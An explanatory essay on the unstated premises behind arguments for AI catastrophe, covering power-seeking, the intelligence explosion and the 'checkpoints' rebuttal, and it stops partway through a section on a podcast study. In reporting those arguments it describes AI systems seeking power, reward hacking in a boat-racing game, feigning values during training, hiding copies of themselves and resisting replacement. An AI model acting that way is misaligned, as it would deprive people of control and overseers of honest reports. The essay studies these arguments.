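# Unstated assumptions in arguments for AI catastrophe, and how to find and test them

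## What the arguments say and what they leave unsaid

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or a comparable, permanent loss, such as people losing control over what happens to them. Estimates of the risk differ widely. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon. Some philosophers doubt that the risk is large enough to deserve special attention.

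The AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so the disagreement is largely about arguments. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, reviews two of them. The first is that AI systems may acquire goals that lead them to take power from people. The second concerns how quickly AI might go from human-level ability to something far beyond it.

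### The argument from power-seeking

An AI system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems would benefit from staying switched on and from having money to pay for research assistants and for computers to search for proofs. The instrumental convergence thesis generalises from cases like this to the claim that certain subgoals, including acquiring resources, staying in operation and improving oneself, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. If they are right, many AI systems may end up seeking power, whatever their developers built them to do.

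A system that seeks power also needs a way to get it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes systems far more capable than any person, which might invent weapons or make a fortune on the stock market. Bales and colleagues list two other routes that don't require such capable systems. Software is easy to copy, so fairly capable systems could become very numerous and cooperate. People might also hand power over, as a military does when it lets AI control its drones. Catastrophe follows if the systems then seize resources that people need to live, or disable people to prevent interference.

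Bostrom argues that a very intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily have good aims, because any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He calls this claim the orthogonality thesis. Developers might build an AI with bad aims by mistake. They often train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and the behaviour they reward isn't always the behaviour they want. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Competition between companies and between governments encourages haste, and a system might behave well in testing and badly afterwards.

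Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and attached a probability to each:

1. People become able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand what power over humans would do for those plans.
2. They have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but look attractive to deploy anyway.
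4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause enormous damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith states each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, defend a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) summarises their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Engineers grow AI systems through training and cannot tell from the resulting billions of numbers what a system will do. The goals that emerge will probably be strange, and a superintelligence with strange goals would win any conflict with humanity.

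### The argument from rapid progress

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave this argument its best-known philosophical form, building on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 under the name "intelligence explosion". In Chalmers's notation, AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

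1. AI will one day exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. Therefore AI++ will one day exist.

Chalmers qualifies every line with "absent defeaters", which sets aside disasters, unwillingness and deliberate prevention. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

The argument depends most heavily on premise 3. A system that is better than people at designing AI can design a better successor, which can design a better one still. For this to continue, gains in intelligence have to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Although the paper states it openly, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries that none of them had focused on it.

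Bostrom's version compares the effort that goes into improving AI with the difficulty of improving it. Once AI systems supply most of that effort, Bostrom expects it to grow in proportion to their capability. The key issue in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much more ability a system gains by applying its existing ability to improving itself.

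The two arguments can be combined. An intelligence explosion could produce systems capable of seizing power, and a power-seeking system would have a reason to start an explosion. But neither argument depends on the other, and Carlsmith explicitly denies that the worry about power-seeking requires a very rapid rise in capabilities.

### Arguments with a missing premise

The argument "It's Sunday, so the pharmacy is shut" is an enthymeme, an argument that leaves out a premise it needs. The conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premise, because the pharmacy might open on Sundays. Adding the premise "the pharmacy always shuts on Sundays" makes the argument valid, which means that its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument is also sound if all its premises are true. These definitions of "valid" and "sound" are the standard ones, as given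 in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*.

Arguments with unstated premises, called enthymemes, are normal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found that even on the long-form Lex Fridman podcast, 76% of speakers' conclusions about AI rested on at least one implicit premise.

An AI example is "power is useful for almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will take power from humanity". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the conclusion goes well beyond the premise. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument relies on the much stronger unstated premise that AI systems would want power so much, and mind the consequences so little, that they would pursue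 it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad argues that the leading defences of this premise fail. As part of the evidence, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer fast, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do if it could gain power, and MIRI can readily answer that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is about. But that answer only removes a reason to doubt the missing premise, which still needs an argument in its favour.

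None of this refutes the conclusion, because a failed argument can still have a true conclusion. The pharmacy may well shut on Sundays, and even if it normally opens then, it may be shut today because the pharmacist is ill. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the three philosophers who wrote the *Philosophy Compass* survey, later reassessed the power-seeking argument in light of recent attacks on its assumptions. According to the abstract in MINT's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kirk-Giannini found that there is still cause for serious concern.

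### Why premises go unstated

Sometimes a premise seems too obvious to mention. *Enthymemes* (2006) quotes an encyclopedia definition in which an enthymeme's missing propositions are "thought too obvious or apparent to require explicit statement". But what seems obvious after twenty years of work on a subject may not seem obvious to a newcomer. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, identifies two premises that the book relies on throughout and barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to form and pursue long-term goals. The other is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

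The reviewer wishes these premises were fatally flawed but concedes that they may not be. MIRI defends the premise about goals in *The Problem*, arguing that nobody completes a long and difficult task without persistently pursuing an objective past every obstacle. So the same people can give almost no argument for a premise in one text and defend it in another, and a critic who has read only the book may think the premise has no defence.

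Sceptics also leave assumptions unstated. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) observed that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician, and concluded that plenty of time remained to solve the problem of giving superintelligent systems safe values. The observation is now out of date, but even at the time the conclusion needed a further premise, that the remaining progress in AI would take longer than solving the safety problem. The article quotes a rough guess for the remaining progress from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: "years, maybe decades". It gives no estimate for the safety problem, so it doesn't show which would take longer.

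An argument can also depend on an unstated assumption about what a word means. In arguing for the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to ends. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon grant that this kind of intelligence might go with any goal, but they argue that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. If they are right, the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses (equivocation), so its premises do not connect in the way they seem to. Bales and colleagues doubt Müller and Cannon's argument because many people in history were intelligent in the richer sense and still threatened large parts of humanity.

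Analogies also rest on unstated assumptions. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, the reasoning goes, so humans should be wary of building something more intelligent than themselves. This assumes that intelligence explains the difference in power and that the same relation would hold between machines and humans. Carlsmith, who shares the wariness, calls the analogy "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas humans can steer much of the process that produces AI.

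Mathematical notation can hide a premise even from a careful reader. Bales and colleagues write the proportionality thesis as

C(t) = a × I(t),

where I(t) is the amount of intelligence available at time t, C(t) is the capacity to design intelligent systems, and a is a positive constant. Multiplying I(t) by a number only makes sense if intelligence comes in amounts, as weight does. Suppose that all anyone can do is rank systems, the way a league table ranks football teams. Then "twice as intelligent" has no meaning and nobody can even state the thesis. Chalmers is open about assuming a measure of intelligence, and offers a way round it: replace intelligence with some narrower ability, such as programming, that feeds its own growth. That ability must still be one that can grow in proportion, so the question about measurement comes back in a smaller form.

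### Three ways for a premise to be load-bearing

An argument may have a dozen unstated premises, most of them harmless. The ones worth looking for are "load-bearing", a term people use for three different properties.

A premise can matter because the conclusion fails without it. Suppose that each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose instead, as Chalmers does when considering objections, that the gains shrink by half each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total gain then never reaches 22%, however many generations follow. Without proportionality, or something close to it, Chalmers's third premise loses its support. Carlsmith's argument doesn't need proportionality, so a premise that is essential to one argument may be unnecessary in another.

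A premise can also matter because learning whether it is true would change one's mind the most. In the online discussion of MIRI's statement, *the problem*, a commenter judged an AI takeover about a third as likely if people had three years of working with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. By that estimate, someone who had put the chance at 30% would lower it to 10%, a large change even though it doesn't refute the conclusion. A strictly necessary premise may have no such effect. Carlsmith's argument requires strong incentives to build capable AI, but a reader who already takes those incentives for granted would learn almost nothing from confirmation of them.

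Settling certain other premises would do the most to bring two people closer together. The reviewer for The Argument agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that humanity would lose to a superintelligence that had long-term goals and no wish to protect people. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether companies could build something like a much better ChatGPT that answers questions brilliantly and wants nothing. That question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change someone's view of the conclusion, and settling it would shrink the gap between the two camps. Settling the length of the near-human period might not. If both sides are equally unsure about it and would revise their estimates by the same amount, they would remain as far apart as before.

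Writing out the two arguments in full, or the replies to them, raises the same four questions. Does "intelligence" mean the same thing in every premise that contains it? How much power over the world does greater intelligence bring? Can AI systems that do AI research accelerate that research, or do the gains diminish? If the research does accelerate, how fast does capability rise?

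## How to write an argument out until the conclusion follows

The pharmacy argument needed only one extra premise. Arguments about AI usually need several, and some of them become visible only after others are in place. The following procedure brings them out one at a time:

1. Fix the conclusion: which outcome, by when, and how likely.
2. List the reasons the author gives, in the author's own words where possible.
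3. Look for a possible world in which those reasons are all true and the conclusion is false.
4. Add the weakest informative premise that rules that world out.
5. Return to step 3, and stop when no such world turns up.
6. Mark each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.

The conclusion comes first because its wording determines which premises the argument needs. Premises that might all be true together are enough for "AI could cause a catastrophe", but "AI will almost certainly cause a catastrophe by 2050" requires each premise to be close to certain. A conclusion may also have parts that need separate support. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, identifies three parts in the claim that an intelligence explosion is coming: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. An argument may establish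 the accelerating growth without establishing the break.

In step 3, a possible world is a consistent story about how things could be, even if it's unlikely. One such story is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't yet follow, and its details usually suggest the missing premise.

The marks in step 6 indicate what sort of evidence would help. Experiments can test a claim about causes. A forecast rests on track records and models, and no measurement can settle a value. A definition can't be false, but changing it may undermine other premises that use the same word. Facts need the most care, because a judgement can easily pass for one. US military doctrine, quoted in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011), defines a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified positions of troops. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993),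 a report for the US Army by the research institute RAND, gives the example "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks", which looks like a fact but relies on indirect measurement.

### Choosing what to add

The logically weakest premise that makes an argument valid is always "if the reasons hold, so does the conclusion". Adding a premise of this form makes the pharmacy argument valid, but it does the same for "it's Sunday, so it will rain". The premise is uninformative because anyone who doubted the original step will doubt it for the same reasons. An informative premise is one that people can investigate without first settling the conclusion. "The pharmacy always shuts on Sundays" is informative because people can check the opening hours on the door.

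A premise can also be too strong. "Every shop in the country shuts on Sundays" makes the argument valid, but one open petrol station refutes it, and that has no bearing on whether the pharmacy is open. Someone who adds this premise and then refutes it has attacked a straw man, a weaker argument than the one the author gave.

A definition sometimes makes a premise empty. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, that conclusion would be true whatever happened. Chalmers avoids this by counting as defeaters only things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

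Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find the same danger in a sceptical argument. Its key premise is that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, such as recklessness or lack of foresight, so reducing frailty would be enough. A possible counterexample is a group of researchers who each work carefully but whose combined results are dangerous. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a frailty too. If every counterexample gets that reply, the premise becomes true of any technology that ever does harm, and the advice to "reduce the relevant frailties" no longer gives any practical guidance.

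### Good's passage, line by line

Chalmers built on a three-sentence passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good first defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In the second sentence, he argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would outdo people at that too and could design "even better machines". He concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In the third sentence, he infers that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

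Good concludes that human intelligence would be left "far behind". An ultraintelligent machine is defined as one that far surpasses everyone, so if "far behind" means no more than that, the conclusion is true of the first such machine and no explosion is necessary. Good must therefore mean that machines go on improving, and quickly. In a note to an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explains that "explosive" means far faster than has ever happened in any science.

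The conclusion is also conditional. Good's 1962 guess that the machines would arrive in 1978 was wrong, but that doesn't refute the conclusion, which covers only what happens once somebody builds one. Written out, the conclusion is that if anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine, machine intelligence will certainly go on to improve faster than any science ever has, until it far exceeds that first machine.

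Good says that the machine could design "even better machines", but doesn't say better than what. Chalmers supplies the comparison. A machine that out-designs humans can design something better than anything humans can design, and since humans designed the machine, it can design something better than itself. But "humans" could mean individuals or a whole group. Suppose ten thousand people at one company designed the machine together. It could be a better designer than any one of them, as Good's definition requires, and still be a worse designer than all of them working together. It would then have no way to improve on itself. So the argument needs a forecast that the machine will out-design the whole organisation that built it.

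Good also infers what would happen from what the machine could do. The machine might design a successor that nobody builds, because a government forbids it or the factory costs too much. It might also refuse to design one, to avoid losing its job. Good takes this second possibility from a science fiction story and answers that the machine could gradually improve itself instead. The argument therefore needs a second forecast, that someone or something will carry out the improvements.

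Even with both forecasts in place, there are worlds without an explosion:

| A world in which no explosion follows | The premise that rules it out | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The designs are excellent, but progress has to wait for new chips, electricity and slow experiments | Design skill is enough to make progress | Cause |
| The easy improvements go first, and each new one takes more effort than the last gain in ability can supply | Each gain outpaces the growing difficulty of the next | Cause |
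| Every machine designs a better one, but each round takes thirty years | The loop repeats quickly | Forecast |
| After two rounds the machines are as good as any machine can be, which is only slightly better than the first | The ceiling is far above us and far above the first such machine | Fact, but nobody has established it |

We could list more premises. For instance, "better" has to keep one meaning throughout the argument, since each machine might be better than the last at mathematics and no better at design. But the six premises already listed are enough to show that Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". He needs all six to get from his stated reasons to the explosion, and although they may all be true, none is true by definition or established by observation.

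Good had given these premises some thought. In his 1962 essay, he considers whether a ceiling would keep machines below the level of gifted humans, and calls it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. The explosion needs a slightly different premise, that there is plenty of room above the first ultraintelligent machine. In a note to the same essay, he suggests that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. He thought there were better explanations for why people aren't more intelligent, among them that a larger head would make them top-heavy. Reading an author's other work before adding premises can show which ones the author had already considered and how they defended them.

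The third sentence has a different problem, which is that people quote only part of it. Chalmers, for example, stops just before the condition about docility. That condition matters a great deal to an argument for catastrophe, because Good predicts an explosion in the passage but not a disaster. He even opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world by one estimate, though he admitted that he wasn't sure whether the value would be positive or negative. An argument that the explosion would be a catastrophe needs at least two more premises, a forecast that the machine won't be docile and a value premise that what it then does is bad.

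### What Chalmers states and what stays hidden

Chalmers's 2010 version states one of the missing premises, the proportionality thesis. Here AI₁ is the first AI system more intelligent than any human, and AI₀ is its creator. A later system counts as the next in the series only if it is more intelligent than its creator by at least the gap between AI₀ and AI₁. The argument needs a premise that keeps the series going, and the proportionality thesis is that whenever a system is that much more intelligent than its creator, it can create something that much more intelligent than anything its creator could have made.

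Chalmers lists three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence might have a ceiling, gains might shrink from one generation to the next, or more intelligent systems might be no better at design. Ruling out all three in one premise keeps the argument short, but each requires different evidence, so anyone who rejects the thesis should say which failure they expect.

As first stated, the thesis is much stronger than the argument needs. It covers every possible system and has no upper limit, so a critic could refute it by pointing out that physics limits any computer. Chalmers therefore weakens it so that it has to hold only for some class of systems that people can start building, for one size of step, and for a limited number of generations, such as a hundred. Whether a hundred generations are enough depends on the size of the step. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence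 and the series starts near the human level, they are enough when each generation is about 4.7% more intelligent than the last (1.047^100 ≈ 100). With gains of 1%, a hundred generations reach only 2.7 times the starting level.

Two of Good's gaps remain. Chalmers says that each step will come "soon after" the one before, and supports this with an extra premise, that the new systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains. That premise rules out slow thinking, but systems that think fast could still have to wait three years for a chip factory before the next step.

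The premise that design skill is enough is now implicit in the word "capacity". A system might have a brilliant design for its successor but no factory to build it in. If we say the system lacks the capacity to create a successor, the case counts against the proportionality thesis. If we say it has the capacity but a defeater got in the way, the thesis survives, but "absent defeaters" then sets aside an ordinary shortage along with disasters and deliberate prevention. Chalmers grants in a footnote that resource limits could be treated either way, and says that this won't matter much. He is right if the aim is to show that superintelligence would come if nothing got in the way, but someone who wants to know whether it will actually come has to decide whether shortages count as a lack of capacity or as a defeater.

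### Grace's search for gaps in the whole case

The full case for catastrophe has many more steps than Good's argument. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces it to three claims:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If these systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it from humans.

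Grace then describes fifteen gaps and sketches what the world might look like if each one matters. This carries out step 3 of the procedure at length. Grace doesn't present the gaps as refutations. Someone may already have filled a given gap, and Grace thinks some can probably be filled.

One gap in the argument is that the first two claims use "goal-directed" in different senses. Companies want systems that can take an objective and work out how to achieve it, which supports the first claim. The second claim requires systems that pursue their objective to any extreme. In Grace's possible world, some AI systems try to make Walmart profitable and others try to win an election for the Democrats. They plan and make forecasts, but they don't try to take over the universe to achieve these goals, because their designers didn't make them behave that way. The missing premise is that the goal-directedness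 companies pay for either is the extreme kind or will become it. Grace gives a reason to doubt this premise. If extreme goal-directedness is as dangerous as the argument says, it will also cause smaller problems for the people who buy such systems, and they will prefer something milder.

The second claim also depends on how hard it is to give an AI human values. Grace points out that a perfect match can't be necessary, since people's values differ from one another's. The argument needs an AI's values to be further from human values than they can be without causing a catastrophe, and nobody has measured either distance. Grace suspects that an AI's values may end up very close to human ones, much as image generators learned from examples what a face looks like and almost never leave out the nose. But Grace adds that a system might understand what its trainers want and only pretend to want it,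 in which case its real values could be almost anything. The comparison with faces therefore rests on an unstated premise that training won't produce systems that pretend.

Part of Grace's objection to the third claim is that seizing power can take too much effort to be worthwhile. Controlling the universe would help Grace find romance, but trying to get control of it would take an absurd amount of effort. Unlike Thorstad's example of robbing a bank, which relied on the other things an agent cares about, this point applies even to an agent with only one goal. To fill this gap, one has to add the premise that seizing power will take AI systems so little effort that it beats the ordinary ways of reaching their goals.

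The combined capability of all AI systems matters too, but the three claims don't include an estimate of it. Systems that are together slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably can.

Grace also objects to the argument as a whole by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from humanity's, and a large corporation can do far more than any one person. By the same reasoning, corporations should have destroyed the world. They haven't, so the actual world is a counterexample and there is no need to invent one. Defenders of the argument can answer that corporations consist of people, who hold them back, or that corporations aren't intelligent or coherent enough. Those answers may be good, but then the argument should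 state the difference as a premise, for example that AI systems won't depend on people who can refuse to go along.

Grace concludes that enough of these uncertainties might turn out badly to make existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. An argument's conclusion has to state the likelihood from the start, because the same gaps undermine the stronger claim but not the weaker one.

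### The checkpoints argument

A popular argument on the other side is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
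3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people have the ability to prevent the catastrophe.

The conclusion needs attention first. People can prevent most house fires, but houses still burn down. Someone deciding whether to worry about AI wants to know whether people *will* prevent the catastrophe, and the three premises don't show that.

Suppose engineers train a system without realising what it can do, and so pass the most important checkpoint without noticing it. Ruling this out requires as a premise the forecast that people will recognise a dangerous system before they build it. Now suppose everyone recognises the danger and ninety-nine developers stop, but the hundredth carries on. Ruling this out requires a second forecast, that people will cooperate well enough to stop every developer.

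Swoboda and colleagues identify these two assumptions and doubt both. AI models have shown abilities that were difficult to predict, which makes danger harder to recognise. As for cooperation, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading lab paused. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because people disagreed in 2023 about whether there was any danger. Labs might behave differently if the danger were plain. But defending the cooperation assumption this way makes the argument depend more on recognition, since the danger would have to become plain in time.

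The argument also has checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Blake Richards and colleagues, sceptics whose article is one source for the reconstruction, argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips. This assumes that the dependence lasts. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence by definition greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, so it could probably find resources without human help, break into weapons systems and hide copies of itself.

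Their reply has a gap too. The definition is about cognitive performance, but power stations and weapons are physical. To connect the two, they need the premise that enough cognitive skill can secure physical resources even when people are trying to withhold them. The two sides rely on opposite unstated premises about how much intelligence can achieve.

### What planners and intelligence analysts add

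Military planners have a similar problem, because a plan rests on many assumptions that nobody wrote down. RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning for this problem. Planners list a plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both important to the plan and vulnerable to events within the planning period. They then choose "signposts", events that would show an assumption is failing. They also look for "shaping actions", which would help keep the assumption true, and "hedging actions", which would prepare them in case it fails. Dewar's 2002 book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, booking the table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action.

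The method tests whether an assumption is important by supposing it is false and seeing whether the plan changes. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of the US Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. One stated assumption was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. It was unimportant by this test, because the Army's plans would stay the same if it fought alone. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, the doctrine would have serious problems. In the sample of assumptions that Dewar and colleagues print, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

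They also advise looking for assumptions behind statements that reflect a real choice, since these reveal more than statements nobody would reject. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because no army would plan to produce the worst. "We will stress offensive operations" is more useful, because an army might sensibly do the opposite, and one can ask what it would have to believe to prefer attack. The same question works on advice about AI. "We should wait for clearer warning signs" reflects a real choice, and it makes sense only if the signs will come while there is still time to act.

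Signposts are useful for any premise marked as a forecast. In 2022 Grace described a possible world in which customers mostly wanted systems like the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output and don't try to bring anything about. By 2026 companies were selling AI agents widely. That counts against the forecast that hardly anyone would want agents, though it doesn't show that these agents are goal-directed in the dangerous sense.

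No planner can know that a list of assumptions is complete. Dewar suggests showing the list to other people and telling them it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which encourages a newcomer to mention a missing one that seems obvious. Dewar concedes that the number of surprises the method has prevented is hard to measure, and the evidence for it is largely stories from the people who developed it. In one, a manufacturing company learned in late 2000 that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue, but the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative.

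Intelligence analysts use a related technique called the key assumptions check. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe it as a systematic effort to make explicit and question the assumptions that guide an analyst's reasoning and interpretation of evidence. Checking how evidence is interpreted is a useful addition because a reconstruction can contain every premise of an argument and still miss an assumption about what the evidence for a premise shows. Thorstad's use of GPT-4o's refusal as evidence depended on such an assumption.

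American intelligence agencies have used such techniques much more since their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but they have hardly checked whether the techniques work. Artner and colleagues found only a few relevant studies, with mixed results. In one study, structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another, and neither experiment tested the key assumptions check. RAND's pilot review found that reports using the techniques considered a broader range of possible outcomes, but the sample was small, and considering a broader range doesn't necessarily make a forecast more accurate. So there is little evidence that people who write out their assumptions end up with truer beliefs. The better reason to write them out is that other people can then see the reasoning and say which part they reject.

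### How the procedure goes wrong

A critic can add a premise that the author doesn't need. Adding "intelligence can grow without limit" to Good's argument makes it easy to refute, but the argument requires only a ceiling far above the first machine. Likewise, the checkpoints argument doesn't require people to recognise every danger. If later checkpoints work at all, people need to notice in time at only one of them. If the author could give up the added premise and keep the conclusion, the premise is too strong. Even a fair reconstruction may differ from what a particular person believes. Swoboda and colleagues say they aimed at a plausible line of thought, not an accurate account of anyone's view, so an objection to their version isn't necessarily an objection to Pinker.

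Another mistake is to examine only one side's assumptions. In 1962 B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good saw that this argument works only if machines stop at the human level, and he thought that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably become ultraintelligent at double the cost. But he gave no support for that figure, and a few lines earlier he had used the word "unquestionably" when predicting an intelligence explosion, though that prediction depends on at least six unstated premises.

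Almost any argument about the future has gaps, so the number people have found in one side's case depends heavily on how hard they have looked. Appointing a devil's advocate may not correct an imbalance in scrutiny. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which doing so didn't necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred.

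People also stop too early, because finding a gap can feel like refuting the argument. Someone who stopped at the machine that refuses to design its successor would miss both Good's answer and a much more serious problem for the argument, the growing difficulty of each improvement. Stopping early can also lead to bad advice. If the only gap someone finds in the checkpoints argument is that people may not recognise a dangerous system, they may recommend only better tests for dangerous abilities. Even with perfect tests, a single developer could read the results and go ahead anyway.

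## Finding premises in texts and in disputes

A person working through a single argument tends to miss the premises they share with its author. Someone who assumes that companies can always buy more computer chips won't imagine the chips running out. Comparing many arguments helps, because one writer may deny what another takes for granted. Researchers have done this by reading a body of literature, by having language models write out the reasoning given in podcast interviews, and by asking opponents what would change their minds.

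### Reading a literature by hand

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, looked for unstated assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic publications, and found 233 entries. They removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject. At least two of the three researchers then read each remaining paper with the same set of questions. The questions covered how the paper defines AI and links it to existential risk, what it assumes about timing and probability, and which background conditions it discusses, such as money, chips and political institutions.

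Many of the papers treat AI and people as competitors, and a considerable share describe dangerous AI as conscious, sentient or autonomous. One divides the future into the periods before and after AI acquires "self-consciousness". Bareis and colleagues object that such papers tend to assume machine consciousness without showing how better performance would produce it. They also found that calculations of dates and probabilities are very common. One author gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within a few years and assumes it will pose an existential risk as soon as it exists.

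They found almost no discussion of background conditions. The papers usually present AI as improving by itself, without mentioning who owns it or where its chips come from. One exception is Thorstad's critique of the singularity hypothesis, which discusses the physical limits on shrinking transistors. Another is a paper by Leggett, which compares uncontrolled AI to a market economy that already manipulates people in pursuit of profit. Grace used a similar comparison to argue against the case for catastrophe, pointing out that corporations haven't destroyed the world.

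Authors sometimes make assumptions that their arguments don't need. The argument from power-seeking is just as strong without the assumption that AI will be conscious, because a chess program can pursue a win whether or not it is conscious, and a more capable system could pursue money in the same way. The argument from rapid progress, like Good's passage, does need an assumption about chips and electricity, and the review suggests that most of the academic literature has not examined it.

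The study's main weakness is its sample. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they searched only for academic articles because they expected the databases' standards to ensure careful argument. That leaves out Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MIRI's statement and Grace's list of gaps. If the better versions of an argument are elsewhere, we can learn little about its strength from flaws in the 81 papers. Bareis and colleagues note that critics of the idea also seem to publish outside these databases.

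Their own view of the subject also affects the results. They want attention to shift from hypothetical catastrophes to AI's present harms, and they describe some of the papers as "quasi-messianic". They mostly use words like "many" and "almost no" to report how common an assumption is, so a reader can't tell whether twenty papers assume machine consciousness or sixty. Their introduction lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the proponents of existential-risk claims, but in an interview covered by *Why They Disagree*, he calls those claims unfounded speculation.

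Bareis and colleagues conclude that these imagined futures are "wishful worries" and that policymakers needn't give them priority. These conclusions don't follow from gaps in the papers. But the team has published the list of papers, so researchers with a different view could code the same texts and see which findings they reproduce.

### Extracting premises with language models

In the 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, three management researchers used language models to analyse almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026, because reading hundreds of long interviews themselves would have taken years. The models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. Two models then separately listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared the two lists and wrote a final version. Where there was a gap in a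 guest's reasoning, the models assumed the guest was coherent and supplied the missing premise.

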